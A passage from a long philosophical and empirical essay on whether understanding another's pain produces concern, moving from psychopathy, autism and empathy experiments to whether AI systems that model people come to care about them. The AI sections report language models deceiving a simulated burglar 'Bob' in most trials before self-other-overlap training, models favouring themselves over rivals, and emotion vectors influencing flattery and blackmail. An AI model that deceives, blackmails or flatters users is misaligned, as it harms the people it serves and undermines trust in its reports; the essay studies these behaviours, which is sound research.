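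Richard Bradley and Christian List, in *Desire-as-Belief Revisited* (2009), also question the first step, which assumes that learning *A* doesn't change how much the agent values each way things could turn out. A Humean may accept this, because Humeans think new information needn't change what anyone fundamentally wants. But someone who thinks that desires follow beliefs about what is good would expect the values to change when those beliefs do. This seems a fair reply, since the argument was supposed to refute that person without assuming that values stay fixed.

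Even if Lewis's argument works, it rules out only an exact match between desire and belief. The belief that agony is bad might still produce some desire to prevent it. The argument also doesn't apply to the view that understanding agony is a feeling, because it concerns degrees of belief in claims, and a feeling is not a claim that someone can be two-thirds sure of. If Lewis was right about Mary, a person who first feels a burn gains abilities and need not become more confident of anything. Pearce thinks the agony itself moves such a person. Lewis's argument is more of a threat to the view that the motive comes from a belief, such as the belief that there is a reason to prevent pain, which Kahane thinks people would learn from a first burn.

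### Whose pain it is

Pearce's claim that agony motivates anyone who feels it still holds up fairly well. Nobody has found a clear case of a person in agony who found it as unpleasant as anyone would but didn't want it to stop. Yudkowsky can accept the claim, because the paperclip maximizer he described feels nothing. He would have more trouble with a version that suffered, since it would probably want something besides paperclips.

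It would want its *own* pain to stop. The patients' pinpricks, Klein's ankle and the hot pan all involve people's responses to pain in their own bodies, so they don't show whether the urge extends to someone else's pain. A paperclip maximizer given a working sense of pain might take better care of its machinery and still treat the people around it exactly as before.

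## People in whom prediction, shared feeling and concern come apart

Almost everyone has felt pain and wanted it to stop, yet people differ greatly in how well they judge other people's pain and how much it bothers them. To test whether predicting others, sharing their feelings and caring about them always go together, psychologists have looked in prisons and clinics for people who are good at one and bad at another. They have also tested whether ordinary people read others better, or care about them more, after living through the same experience.

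### What psychopaths can do when asked

Researchers often identify psychopaths with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, on which an interviewer scores a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, such as charm and lack of remorse. In the United States, a score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 1% of the general population and 15–25% of adult prisoners meet this standard. The checklist covers lack of empathy, so an interviewer has judged high scorers to be unfeeling before anyone tests them.

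Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. The men watched film clips in which one person hurt another's hand, then watched again while trying to imagine what the person being hurt felt. The experimenters then hurt the men's own hands in the same way. During the first viewing, the brain regions that responded to the men's own pain were less active in the offenders than in the other men. Most of this difference disappeared when the offenders tried to imagine the feeling.

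This result bears on the claim that anyone able to share another's pain will be moved by it, because the offenders seemed able to share it but did not until someone asked them to. Pearce could reply that they would be kinder if they shared it all the time. The scans cannot rule this out, because they did not measure whether the offenders came to care about the person with the hurt hand. Also, two people with activity in the same brain region may not have the same feeling.

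In a larger scanning study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), 121 incarcerated men looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. Men with high psychopathy scores responded much as the others did when they imagined being hurt themselves, but not when they imagined someone else being hurt. It is therefore still uncertain whether psychopaths can share other people's pain at will.

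Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) gave 106 male prisoners a task that involved no feelings. Each prisoner saw a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, and had to say either how many dots he could see or how many the figure could see. If there are three dots and one is behind the figure, most people take slightly longer to say that they see three, apparently because they can't help noticing that the figure sees only two. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were as good as the others at saying what the figure saw, but the figure's view slowed them less when they reported what they saw themselves.

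If this is right, people can take someone's viewpoint without being influenced by it. The prisoners could work out what the figure saw without letting it affect their own answers, much as shminux thought a well-designed machine should. But Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues (2014) found that an arrow pointing at some of the dots slows ordinary people about as much as the figure does, so the task may measure where people direct their attention more than what they think someone else can see.

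Chang and colleagues conclude that psychopaths can work out what others think and feel when they have a reason to, but tend not to otherwise. This would explain how a psychopath can plan an elaborate fraud around his victim's hopes and then fail to notice that his sister is upset. It also suggests that most people may keep track of others' feelings *because* they care about them, in which case much everyday understanding comes from concern instead of producing it.

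### How much of the popular picture survives

Pooled studies give a less dramatic picture of psychopaths than films do, and at times the 2013 thread, where they read people perfectly and feel nothing for them. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. The table shows how far each group scored below its comparison group, in standard deviations.

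| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People higher in psychopathy | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | 0.43 | 0.11 |

These gaps are small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 41% of the people higher in psychopathy would score above the comparison group's average on cognitive empathy, and about 34% would on affective empathy. So the typical psychopath has some affective empathy and no special insight into people. In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) also found that people with more psychopathic traits did somewhat worse on tests of working out what others think and feel.

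Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires in which people describe their own empathy. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026), people with more psychopathic traits tended to rate themselves as worse at understanding others' feelings, with a correlation of −0.54 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). When the same people took a test of this ability, the correlation was close to zero. Their ratings may have reflected how seldom they try to understand others' feelings rather than how well they can.

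Results from other tests are mixed. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (2022) found no clear relation between prisoners' psychopathy scores and how well they could name a person's state of mind from a photograph of the eyes. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), people who scored high on "meanness", one of the traits that make up psychopathy, did better than others, partly because they were less likely to read too much into what people did. People with psychopathic traits do worse on harder tests. In one described by Chang and colleagues, teenagers watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party, and those with more callous traits were worse at judging what the guests felt.

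Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is much of a deficit to explain. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises their review of 66 studies that used the checklist, in which 89% of 1,672 results were not statistically significant. Small studies can miss real differences, and these had an average of 87 participants. If half of the participants were psychopaths, a study of that size would detect a gap of 0.22 less than one time in five, and a gap of 0.40 a little under half the time. But even at those rates, more than 11% of the results would have been significant, and the larger studies had a lower proportion of significant results. The true gaps may therefore be even smaller than the pooled figures, at least among prisoners.

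The popular picture is thus a poor description of psychopaths in general. But the argument about understanding depends only on whether someone can predict people well without caring about them, and the evidence for that is better. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (2026) compared men with high psychopathy scores to men who rated themselves equally good at taking other people's perspectives, and found that the high scorers reported less concern. This suggests that predictive understanding can vary separately from concern, though the study relied on the men's own reports of both.

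Shared feeling may also vary separately from concern. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, reports a survey of 300 adults by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards, who measured understanding, shared feeling and concern with separate questions. Callous people reported less shared feeling and less concern. But egocentric people, who focus mainly on their own needs, reported only less concern once the analysis accounted for the other measures. They could apparently feel sad when a friend cried and still have little wish to help. However, self-centred people may not be the best judges of how much they share other people's feelings.

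Narcissists are slightly closer than psychopaths to the popular picture of someone who understands other people's feelings but doesn't share them. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) pooled 14 studies of people outside clinics and prisons. People with more narcissistic traits reported slightly less affective empathy (a correlation of −0.13), but their reported cognitive empathy did not differ significantly.

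### Autism and alexithymia

An autistic boy may not realise that his joke has hurt a friend, but be very upset when someone tells him. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 who had autism, psychopathic tendencies, other behaviour problems or none of these (the comparison group). The autistic boys had more trouble working out what people were thinking, but reported as much feeling for victims of aggression as the comparison group. The boys with psychopathic tendencies worked out what people were thinking about as well as the comparison group, but cared less about the victims.

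*Dissecting empathy* (2013) describes a similar division among 110 young adults who were not patients. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but took their perspectives as well as anyone, while those with more autistic traits had the opposite pattern. So concern for someone does not require much skill at predicting what they think or feel.

These tests measure how well autistic people read people who mostly aren't autistic. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that the difficulty is mutual, because non-autistic people also misread autistic people. That would fit Davidson's view that interpreters depend on what they share with the person they interpret, and it would mean that some of the autistic boys' errors came from unfamiliarity with non-autistic people.

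Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Someone with it may notice a tight chest and not know whether they are angry or afraid. It is common among autistic people, and may explain some of the coldness that others attribute to autism. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful shocks. The strength of the response in a brain region involved in shared pain depended on how much alexithymia the person had, not on whether they were autistic.

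Trouble naming one's own feelings, or alexithymia, thus seems to reduce shared feeling, which gives some support to the idea that people understand others' pain through their own. But it predicts callousness only weakly. The meta-analysis *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* reports a correlation of just 0.21 between alexithymia and psychopathy, so alexithymia accounts for little of the variation in psychopathy.

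### Judging a pain one has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain, unlike patients with pain asymbolia, who say that a pinprick hurts but don't mind it. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) asked 12 people born without pain sensation to judge other people's pain. They rated the pain in videos of faces about as highly as people with normal sensation did. When videos showed accidents but not how the victim reacted, their ratings were lower and more variable than other people's, and they found the accidents less upsetting to watch. Their ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ significantly from other people's.

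Danziger and colleagues later scanned people with the same condition. According to *Walking a fine line*, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond to others' pain in most people, also responded in these patients. Some other regions responded more strongly in patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about affective empathy. In the earlier experiment, the more empathic patients had also inferred more pain.

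These patients are evidence against the claim that people must know what pain is like to recognise it or respond to it. They can tell from a wince and a groan that something is wrong. But having felt pain themselves would apparently have helped them when all they could see was a hammer coming down on a thumb. Yudkowsky could say that they lacked information, and that experience is a convenient way to get it but not the only one, since they had apparently learned from other people how much the situations described in words would hurt.

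The patients are still very different from a machine that feels nothing. They have been frightened, lonely and sick, and can guess that a burn is unpleasant in the same general way. We can't tell from them how well a mind that had never found anything unpleasant would judge pain.

### Whether having been there makes people accurate

In *Giving Birth to Empathy*, Sara Hodges and colleagues (2010) showed videos of new mothers talking about motherhood to three groups of viewers, who were other new mothers, women pregnant with their first child and women without children. The viewers guessed what the mothers in the videos had been thinking at particular moments, which the mothers had already told the researchers. The new mothers among the viewers reported more concern and felt that they understood better, but their guesses were hardly any more accurate.

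Knowing what an experience is like therefore doesn't guarantee better prediction, even among people who are confident that it does. Two mothers with babies of the same age may be thinking about different things, one about how little she slept and the other about her job. The finding about concern is more useful to Pearce, because the women who knew what new motherhood was like seemed to care more. But they may have cared because the women in the videos were people like them. Supporters of the same football club care about one another in this way without having learned anything about one another's inner lives.

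People who haven't had an experience can try to imagine it. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on whether this helps. The tasks included telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies and predicting what a spouse would enjoy. The researchers told some participants to put themselves in the other person's place. This did not generally make them more accurate, though it sometimes made them more confident. Talking to the other person did make people more accurate.

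These results show that trying harder to see things as another person sees them can fail to reduce someone's errors. A husband who vividly imagines how much his wife will enjoy a surprise party may just be imagining how much he would enjoy one. The results don't show that simulation is useless, because the participants without instructions may have been imagining the other person's perspective anyway.

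### Whether having been there makes people kind

In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (2015), Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren tested whether people who have endured a hardship feel more compassion for someone struggling with it. In one study, participants in a plunge into icy Lake Michigan read about a man who lost his nerve at the last minute. Those who read about him a week after their plunge felt less compassion and more contempt for him than those who had not yet jumped.

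In another study, people judged a man who could not find work and had started selling drugs. Those who had overcome unemployment in the past judged him more harshly than those who were unemployed at the time or had never been unemployed. In a study about a bullied teenager, people who had been bullied themselves were more compassionate than others when he coped, but less compassionate when he lashed out violently.

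These studies count against the claim that knowing what a hardship is like leads to concern for anyone who suffers it. But Pearce could reply with Ruttan and colleagues' own explanation. They think people forget how hard the experience was and remember only that they got through it. A man who no longer remembers how cold the lake felt has lost some of his understanding, and he may have become less compassionate as a result. People who were still out of work showed more compassion, which fits this explanation.

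Present pain does not have a consistent effect either. In *It's probably like a web* (2026), all the women interviewed about their chronic pain said that it had increased their empathy for people in difficulty. One said that when her pain was at its worst, she felt so desperate that she could see her own struggles in other people. But in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025), those in chronic pain were less inclined to respond helpfully to others. These patients were still in pain, so they had not forgotten what it is like. They may have had little attention to spare, and a superintelligence that felt everyone's agony at once would have the same problem.

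### Helping or getting away

The American psychologist Daniel Batson designed an experiment to find out when people who see someone in distress help, and when they just leave. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson and colleagues (1981) had 44 women students watch someone called Elaine, who appeared to be receiving electric shocks and finding them very hard to bear. The students then had a chance to take her place. If they didn't, half of them could leave after watching two of the ten rounds of shocks, while the others would have to watch all ten.

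To vary how much concern the students felt, the experimenters told some that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own and told the others that hers were very different. The table shows how many offered to take her place.

| | Free to leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Different from Elaine (less concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Similar to Elaine (more concern) | 91% | 82% |

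Most students who felt little concern helped only when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, while those who felt more concern usually helped even if they could have left. So being disturbed by someone's pain does not by itself lead people to relieve it, as they may only want to stop being disturbed. All the students saw the same suffering, but a few facts about Elaine's interests strongly affected whether they helped. With only 11 students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but Batson found the same pattern in several later experiments.

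Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) explained these results by arguing that people help those they feel close to because they see part of themselves in the other person, which blurs the line between self and other. In their experiments, this sense of oneness predicted people's willingness to help better than concern did. If oneness is the real cause of helping, weakening the sense of being a separate person might make people more helpful, as Pearce expects it to do in a superintelligence.

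But help given this way isn't impartial. In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and colleagues told students about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. Of those who tried to imagine how Sheri felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who tried to stay objective. Imagining Sheri's feelings led students to care more about her and to favor her over the other children. Pearce could answer that they should have imagined the other children's feelings too, but even then they would need a reason to treat all the children equally.

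### Mirror-touch synaesthesia

Pearce modelled his superintelligence on people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. If feeling other people's sensations as one's own makes a mind benevolent, these people should be at least a little more caring than others.

Mirror-touch synaesthetes at first seemed to be more empathetic than other people. Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward (2007) gave ten of them an empathy questionnaire. Their total scores were no different from other people's, but they averaged 17.2 on the part about emotional reactions to others, compared with 13.6 for other people. Banissy and Ward (2013) point out in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia* that most people's brains respond to the sight of someone else being touched or in pain without producing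 any conscious sensation. On this view, the synaesthetes have a stronger form of a response that nearly everyone has.

In *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (2016), Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 46 synaesthetes and 46 people without synaesthesia. This time the synaesthetes scored slightly lower on emotional reactions (12.6 compared with 14.0), but the difference could easily be due to chance. They were no better at recognising emotions from faces or eyes, and they scored lower on social skills. Baron-Cohen and colleagues suggest the earlier result may have been a fluke, since it came from one part of one questionnaire and only ten synaesthetes.

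The synaesthetes also watched videos in which someone touched a person, a fan, a lamp or a loudspeaker. On average, they rated the sensations on their own bodies at 1.5 out of 5 for people and 1.1 for objects. A lamp has no experience to understand, so most of what they felt can't have depended on representing another mind.

The later study also has weaknesses. Its participants diagnosed themselves, and fewer than a third of the original volunteers did the video task that could confirm the diagnosis. Of the 135 volunteers who passed the medical screening, 30% reported having autism, but the researchers had recruited partly through a database of people interested in autism research. Newer work has not settled the matter. *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* (2022) cites evidence that people with the condition are easily influenced by others' emotions and better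 at noticing subtle expressions. Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no such advantage with stronger expressions.

These studies of synaesthetes are the closest anyone has come to testing Pearce's prediction on people, and they give it little support. But the test is weak, because feeling a faint tickle on the cheek is very different from feeling someone else's terror, and none of the studies measured whether the synaesthetes helped anyone.

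### What would count against "full" understanding

These studies strongly suggest that ordinary understanding does not guarantee concern. Psychopathic boys can follow what a victim is thinking, former swimmers can despise someone for fearing the cold, and students can watch a woman in pain and walk out. A defender of Pearce can accept this and still say that none of these people *fully* understood. On this view, the boys felt too little, the swimmers had forgotten, and the students saw Elaine's pain only from the outside. The defender could say the same of Scheler's cruel person, who senses the victim's pain and enjoys it.

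Pearce's claim is about a mind that no human has, so no human case can refute it. But if it is true, people should still care more about a pain the better they grasp it. An experiment by Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way (2016), reported in *From Painkiller to Empathy Killer*, suggests that they do. Participants who took acetaminophen (paracetamol) found loud blasts of noise less unpleasant than those who took a placebo did, and also responded with less empathy when they imagined someone else hearing the noise.

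That is what Pearce's view predicts, but Yudkowsky could accept it too, because he thinks humans use their own feelings to respond to others'. A better test would help people who don't already care about someone to understand that person's pain more fully, and see how they respond. Researchers could give volunteers the same painful heat as a stranger they have reason to dislike, and check how well each volunteer can recognise and imagine that level of pain. They could then offer the volunteers the chance to give up part of their fee to spare the stranger another dose.

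Pearce's view would gain a good deal of support if the volunteers who best understood the pain gave up more, even for someone they disliked. It would count against the view if they gave up no more than the rest, or enjoyed the stranger's pain more because they knew exactly how it felt. A defender could still say that concern appears only when understanding is complete, just as water boils only when it reaches 100 degrees. But we know why water boils at that temperature, and the defender would need to explain why the last small improvement in someone's understanding of a pain should make them kind when the earlier ones had not.

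## Do machines that learn to model people come to care about them?

Training a machine to understand people might tend to make it care about them, even if understanding people does not entail caring about them. Similarly, most doctors know anatomy and wash their hands because medical schools teach both, though nobody could deduce the need for clean hands from knowing where the arteries are.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this weaker claim, because a training method might produce some of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals far more often than others. If nearly every machine that learned to predict people turned out kind, a paperclip maximizer would still be possible, but there would be less reason to expect one. Researchers can also start to test the weaker claim on existing machines, whereas Pearce's claim is about a mind that nobody has built.

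### How concern might spill over

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, suggests a way for this to happen. Millidge, who works on both AI and neuroscience, thinks that feeling for others began as a by-product of how mammals learn:

1. The brain builds a world model, a general picture of how things are, by learning to predict what its senses will report.
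2. Rewards and punishments such as food and pain are few and simple, while the situations an animal might face are endless. The brain can't try them all, so it learns a reward predictor, which estimates how good or bad a situation will be, including situations the animal only imagines while planning.
3. The world model gives "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" similar internal codes, because much of what there is to know about being hurt is the same whoever it happens to. Two separate sets of concepts would take up about twice the space and need about twice the experience to learn.
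4. A predictor that has learned to score "I am hurt" badly will therefore score "you are hurt" badly too. The animal will tend to avoid plans that hurt others, even though all its rewards are selfish.

Millidge cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. The theory also predicts that animals will feel most for creatures similar to themselves, as people tend to. But natural selection could have produced the same pattern by favouring animals that cared about their relatives, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

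In Millidge's account, modelling other minds does not by itself produce concern. Millidge expects any powerful enough learner to model people's thoughts, because doing so improves its predictions. AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's argument, would do this superbly and feel nothing for anyone. It never has to estimate rewards from limited experience, so it has no reward predictor that could mistakenly treat another's injury as painful to itself. In Millidge's account this mistake is what makes animals kind, whereas Pearce thinks selfishness comes from an error that a better mind would correct.

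### The reply about tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the brain would soon correct the error. Tofu and feta look similar, but someone can love tofu and dislike feta without ever confusing the two. A child who has eaten only tofu might look forward to feta until the first bite. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs might be pleased to see someone else get one. But the baby gets no hug, so the reward predictor learns the difference, and Byrnes doubts that the feeling would last five minutes.

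A small example shows where the two accounts differ. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −10 when it is hurt and 0 otherwise. Its world model records whether someone is hurt and whether that someone is the agent. The table gives the reward estimates of three predictors.

| Situation | Actual reward | Predictor 1: has seen only the agent's own injuries | Predictor 2: has seen everyone's, can only add | Predictor 3: has seen everyone's, can combine |
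|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am hurt | −10 | −10 | −7.5 | −10 |
| You are hurt | 0 | −10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| I am fine | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| You are fine | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Predictor 1's training never required it to distinguish who is hurt, so it gives your injury the same bad score as the agent's own. This is Millidge's effect. Predictor 2 is also trained on cases where you are hurt and the agent feels nothing, but it can only add a score for "hurt" to a score for "me". When the four situations (you or the agent, hurt or unhurt) are equally common, its best fit still scores your injury as slightly bad. Predictor 3 can give a separate score to the combination of "hurt" and "me", so it learns to score your injury as neutral. Byrnes expects brains to end up like predictor 3, because a world model detailed enough to be useful has to distinguish my eating lunch from your eating it.

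He accepts that some overlap remains. Thinking about a friend's happiness probably uses some of the same neurons as being happy, and evolution may have built compassion partly out of this overlap. But in that case compassion needed an extra mechanism, which a machine would not acquire automatically.

One commenter argued that because people predict others by simulating them, the simulated feelings would carry over to the person doing the simulating. Byrnes answered that a feeling carries over only if the reason for it does. A sociopath who sees a man get punched may be reminded of being punched, and then remember that this time it won't hurt. Another commenter described making a sudden comeback in a strategy game and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay. The commenter doubted that a more accurate simulation would have changed this reaction.

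Byrnes still has to explain why adults wince when they see someone punched in the stomach. He suspects that the brain detects when a thought is a simulation of somebody else and withholds the correction. In their exchange under the earlier post, Millidge agreed that people often become less sensitive with exposure, and suggested that the brain may add real rewards or punishments depending on whether the sufferer is a friend or an enemy. So both think that lasting human compassion probably depends on more than spillover. Millidge also agreed that strong optimization would probably remove the effect from a machine, and now presents the effect as a starting point that designers could strengthen.

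### When the feeling would last

Whether a machine keeps the feeling depends first on when it stops learning. *Social drives 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, says that desires persist only as long as they predict reward, but it assumes continuous learning, as in a brain. If a company trains a system and then releases it without further training, the system could keep a mistaken kindness that more experience would have removed. That kindness would be fragile, because the next round of training might remove it.

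The feeling could also last if other people's welfare really did affect the machine's rewards. One commenter on Byrnes's post cited young social animals that can't survive unless the others in their group are doing well. Byrnes answered that such concern should end when the dependence does. He compared it to driving, which was forbidden and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but which he started doing without a second thought once he was old enough.

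For the feeling to disappear, a machine must be able to tell itself from others, and current language models do this easily. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour themselves over rival models, and that this depends on which model they have been told they are. The experimenters used one sentence of instructions to tell Llama, Meta's model, that it was Qwen, a rival from Alibaba, and did the same with other pairs. These preferences between companies' products are very different from pain, but they show that the distinction between self and other can already influence how a model values things.

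Chatbots also fit Millidge's account poorly because it requires rewards based on the machine's own good and bad states, such as having a burned hand. Companies mostly reward chatbots for replies that get good ratings, which are not much like such states. If a chatbot acts kindly, it more likely learned this directly, from the writing of kind people and from rewards for kind replies.

Designers can also put regard for others into the goal itself. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built a learning agent that judges a situation by both its value to the agent and its estimated value to other agents nearby. The estimate assumes that some things, such as physical harm, are bad for everyone. This agent is considerate because its designers gave weight to others (the *w* in the earlier example with the 10 paperclips), so its behaviour is not evidence that modelling others leads to caring.

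### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made an argument similar to Millidge's in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought companies should aim to build an AI that cares about sentient life, and that this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too. As evidence he mentioned mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same, as well as people's empathy for animals. He thought this empathy emerges because we model others with "the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which is the most efficient way to do it.

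Efficiency is a good reason to expect some sharing of circuits, as Byrnes accepts. But a shared circuit need not give the same output for both people, just as a pocket calculator can work out my debts and yours without making me want to pay yours. Sutskever would also need to explain why further learning doesn't teach the system to treat the two cases differently.

Human empathy for animals is weak support for the idea that machines that model people will care about them. Sutskever half admitted this when he said that some people might think there isn't enough of that empathy. A commenter on Millidge's post said they avoid thinking about how hamburger meat is made because watching it would put them off burgers. Someone who feels an animal's distress can look away, like the students who could stop watching Elaine's electric shocks, and a machine might do the same.

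Patel objected to the goal more than to the mechanism. There may eventually be trillions of AIs, and if they are sentient, humans will be a tiny fraction of sentient beings. An AI that cared about all of them equally might not leave humans in control of much. Sutskever conceded his criterion might not be the best one. He also said people might not like what a very powerful system did if it cared single-mindedly for sentient life, and he wanted the power of such systems capped in some way. Pearce's benevolent superintelligence raised the same worry, since it might replace people with something happier.

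Later in the interview, Sutskever said that people's social desires, such as wanting to be in good standing with others, are "baked in" by evolution. He found it mysterious how genes could specify anything so abstract, and rejected his own best guess, that they target a particular brain region. If compassion is one of these built-in desires, a machine would not acquire it through efficient modelling alone. He could reply that evolution supplied the desire for a good reputation while compassion came from shared circuits. He would then have to explain why the built-in desire is so much more reliable than the one that supposedly needs no building in, since people with very little compassion often care a great deal about their reputations.

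### Making a model treat others as it treats itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create the overlap deliberately in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They started from findings that unusually altruistic people show more similar brain responses to their own and others' distress. They gave language models pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between its internal activity on the two prompts.

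They then tested the models on a story in which the model and Bob both want the expensive item and Bob asks where it is. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap item counts as deception. Before the training, all three models also deceived Bob almost every time in a second story, "Treasure Hunt", which the training did not cover.

| Model | Deceived Bob before training | When asked to be honest | After training | After training, in "Treasure Hunt" |
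|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The fall is large, and for the two bigger models it also appeared in the new story. The models could still predict where Bob would look for an object when his information differed from theirs. Two of them were right every time, as before, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 95%. So training changed how the models treated Bob but barely affected their ability to track his beliefs, as one would expect if prediction and motivation are separate.

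It is less clear that the training gave the models anything like concern. The obvious answer to "Which room would you suggest to yourself?" is the room with the valuable item. A model trained to process the question about Bob in the same way will tend to give the same answer, so it will be honest whether or not it gives any weight to Bob's interests. Telling a burglar where the valuables are is also unkind to the owner of the house.

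The link between overlap and honesty is also uncertain. Gemma's deception rate fell from 100% to 9.4%, but its average overlap did not change on the measure that Carauleanu and colleagues used for the other models. They found more overlap only when they looked at a different set of layers. The request to be honest was a very weak baseline, so comparing the method with ordinary training on honest answers would help show whether overlap matters.

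In a further experiment, a simulated blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent followed it. The blue agent was rewarded when the red one went to the wrong landmark, so it learned to mislead the red agent. The researchers then trained the blue agent to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was in view, while still rewarding it for deception. The blue agent began to behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

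This bears on Byrnes's argument, because it suggests that steady pressure can stop a learner from exploiting a difference that would benefit it. But the blue agent could have the same activity with and without the red agent simply by ignoring the red agent. It would then go straight to the goal and mislead nobody. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were simple and that they have not tried the method on systems that hide their intentions over long periods.

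### What language models represent about emotions

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have looked for emotions inside a model that nobody had altered to make it more empathetic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about each emotion and subtracted the average over all the stories. This left an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity they could then look for elsewhere.

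The vectors' activity depends on the meaning of a situation as well as its wording. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The model was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood, like the adult in Darwall's example who is sad for a child who doesn't know she is ill.

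The model also tracks which person feels which emotion. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is angry, a later "her" reactivates the emotion of the friend it refers to. When users were frightened, bored or annoyed, the model's emotion pattern at the end of their message correlated only weakly (0.11) with its pattern just before the reply. In all of these conversations, the "loving" vector rose before the reply.

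These results fit the point on which Millidge and Byrnes agree. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the vectors from stories about invented characters, and the same vectors affect the model's choices when it speaks as itself, so the model uses one code for both itself and others. The results don't show whether a reward predictor would confuse the two. Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, considers it debatable whether emotional processing in language models can teach us about brains.

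A model can contain information about an emotion without using it, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) points out, so researchers also have to intervene and see what changes. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotion patterns in other models were similar across languages, and that changing these patterns changed the emotion in the models' writing.

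These interventions are evidence about motivation, at least in the limited sense that the patterns affect what a model chooses and writes. It is harder to say whether any of this amounts to concern for the user. Emotion vectors also affect how often the model flatters people or resorts to blackmail. But when a user said they had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, activation of the "loving" vector rose and the reply began with an unwelcome warning, which is better evidence of concern than soothing words would be.

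But Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and honest, so the warning doesn't show that modelling people made Claude care about them. To test that, researchers could train a system to predict people without ever rewarding it for treating them well, and without filling its training data with examples of kindness. They could then check whether it gave up some reward to spare someone harm, and whether it still did so after learning that the harm would have no bad consequences for it.

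### Working people out and winning them over

*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) reports that language models get better at inferring what a person thinks when their answers start with words about putting oneself in that person's shoes. Eyal, Steffel and Epley found that similar instructions did not generally make humans more accurate. Perhaps the phrase leads a model to use information it would otherwise ignore. Either way, the result concerns predictive understanding, and Byrnes notes that people don't call a captor empathetic just for being good at putting herself in her victim's shoes.

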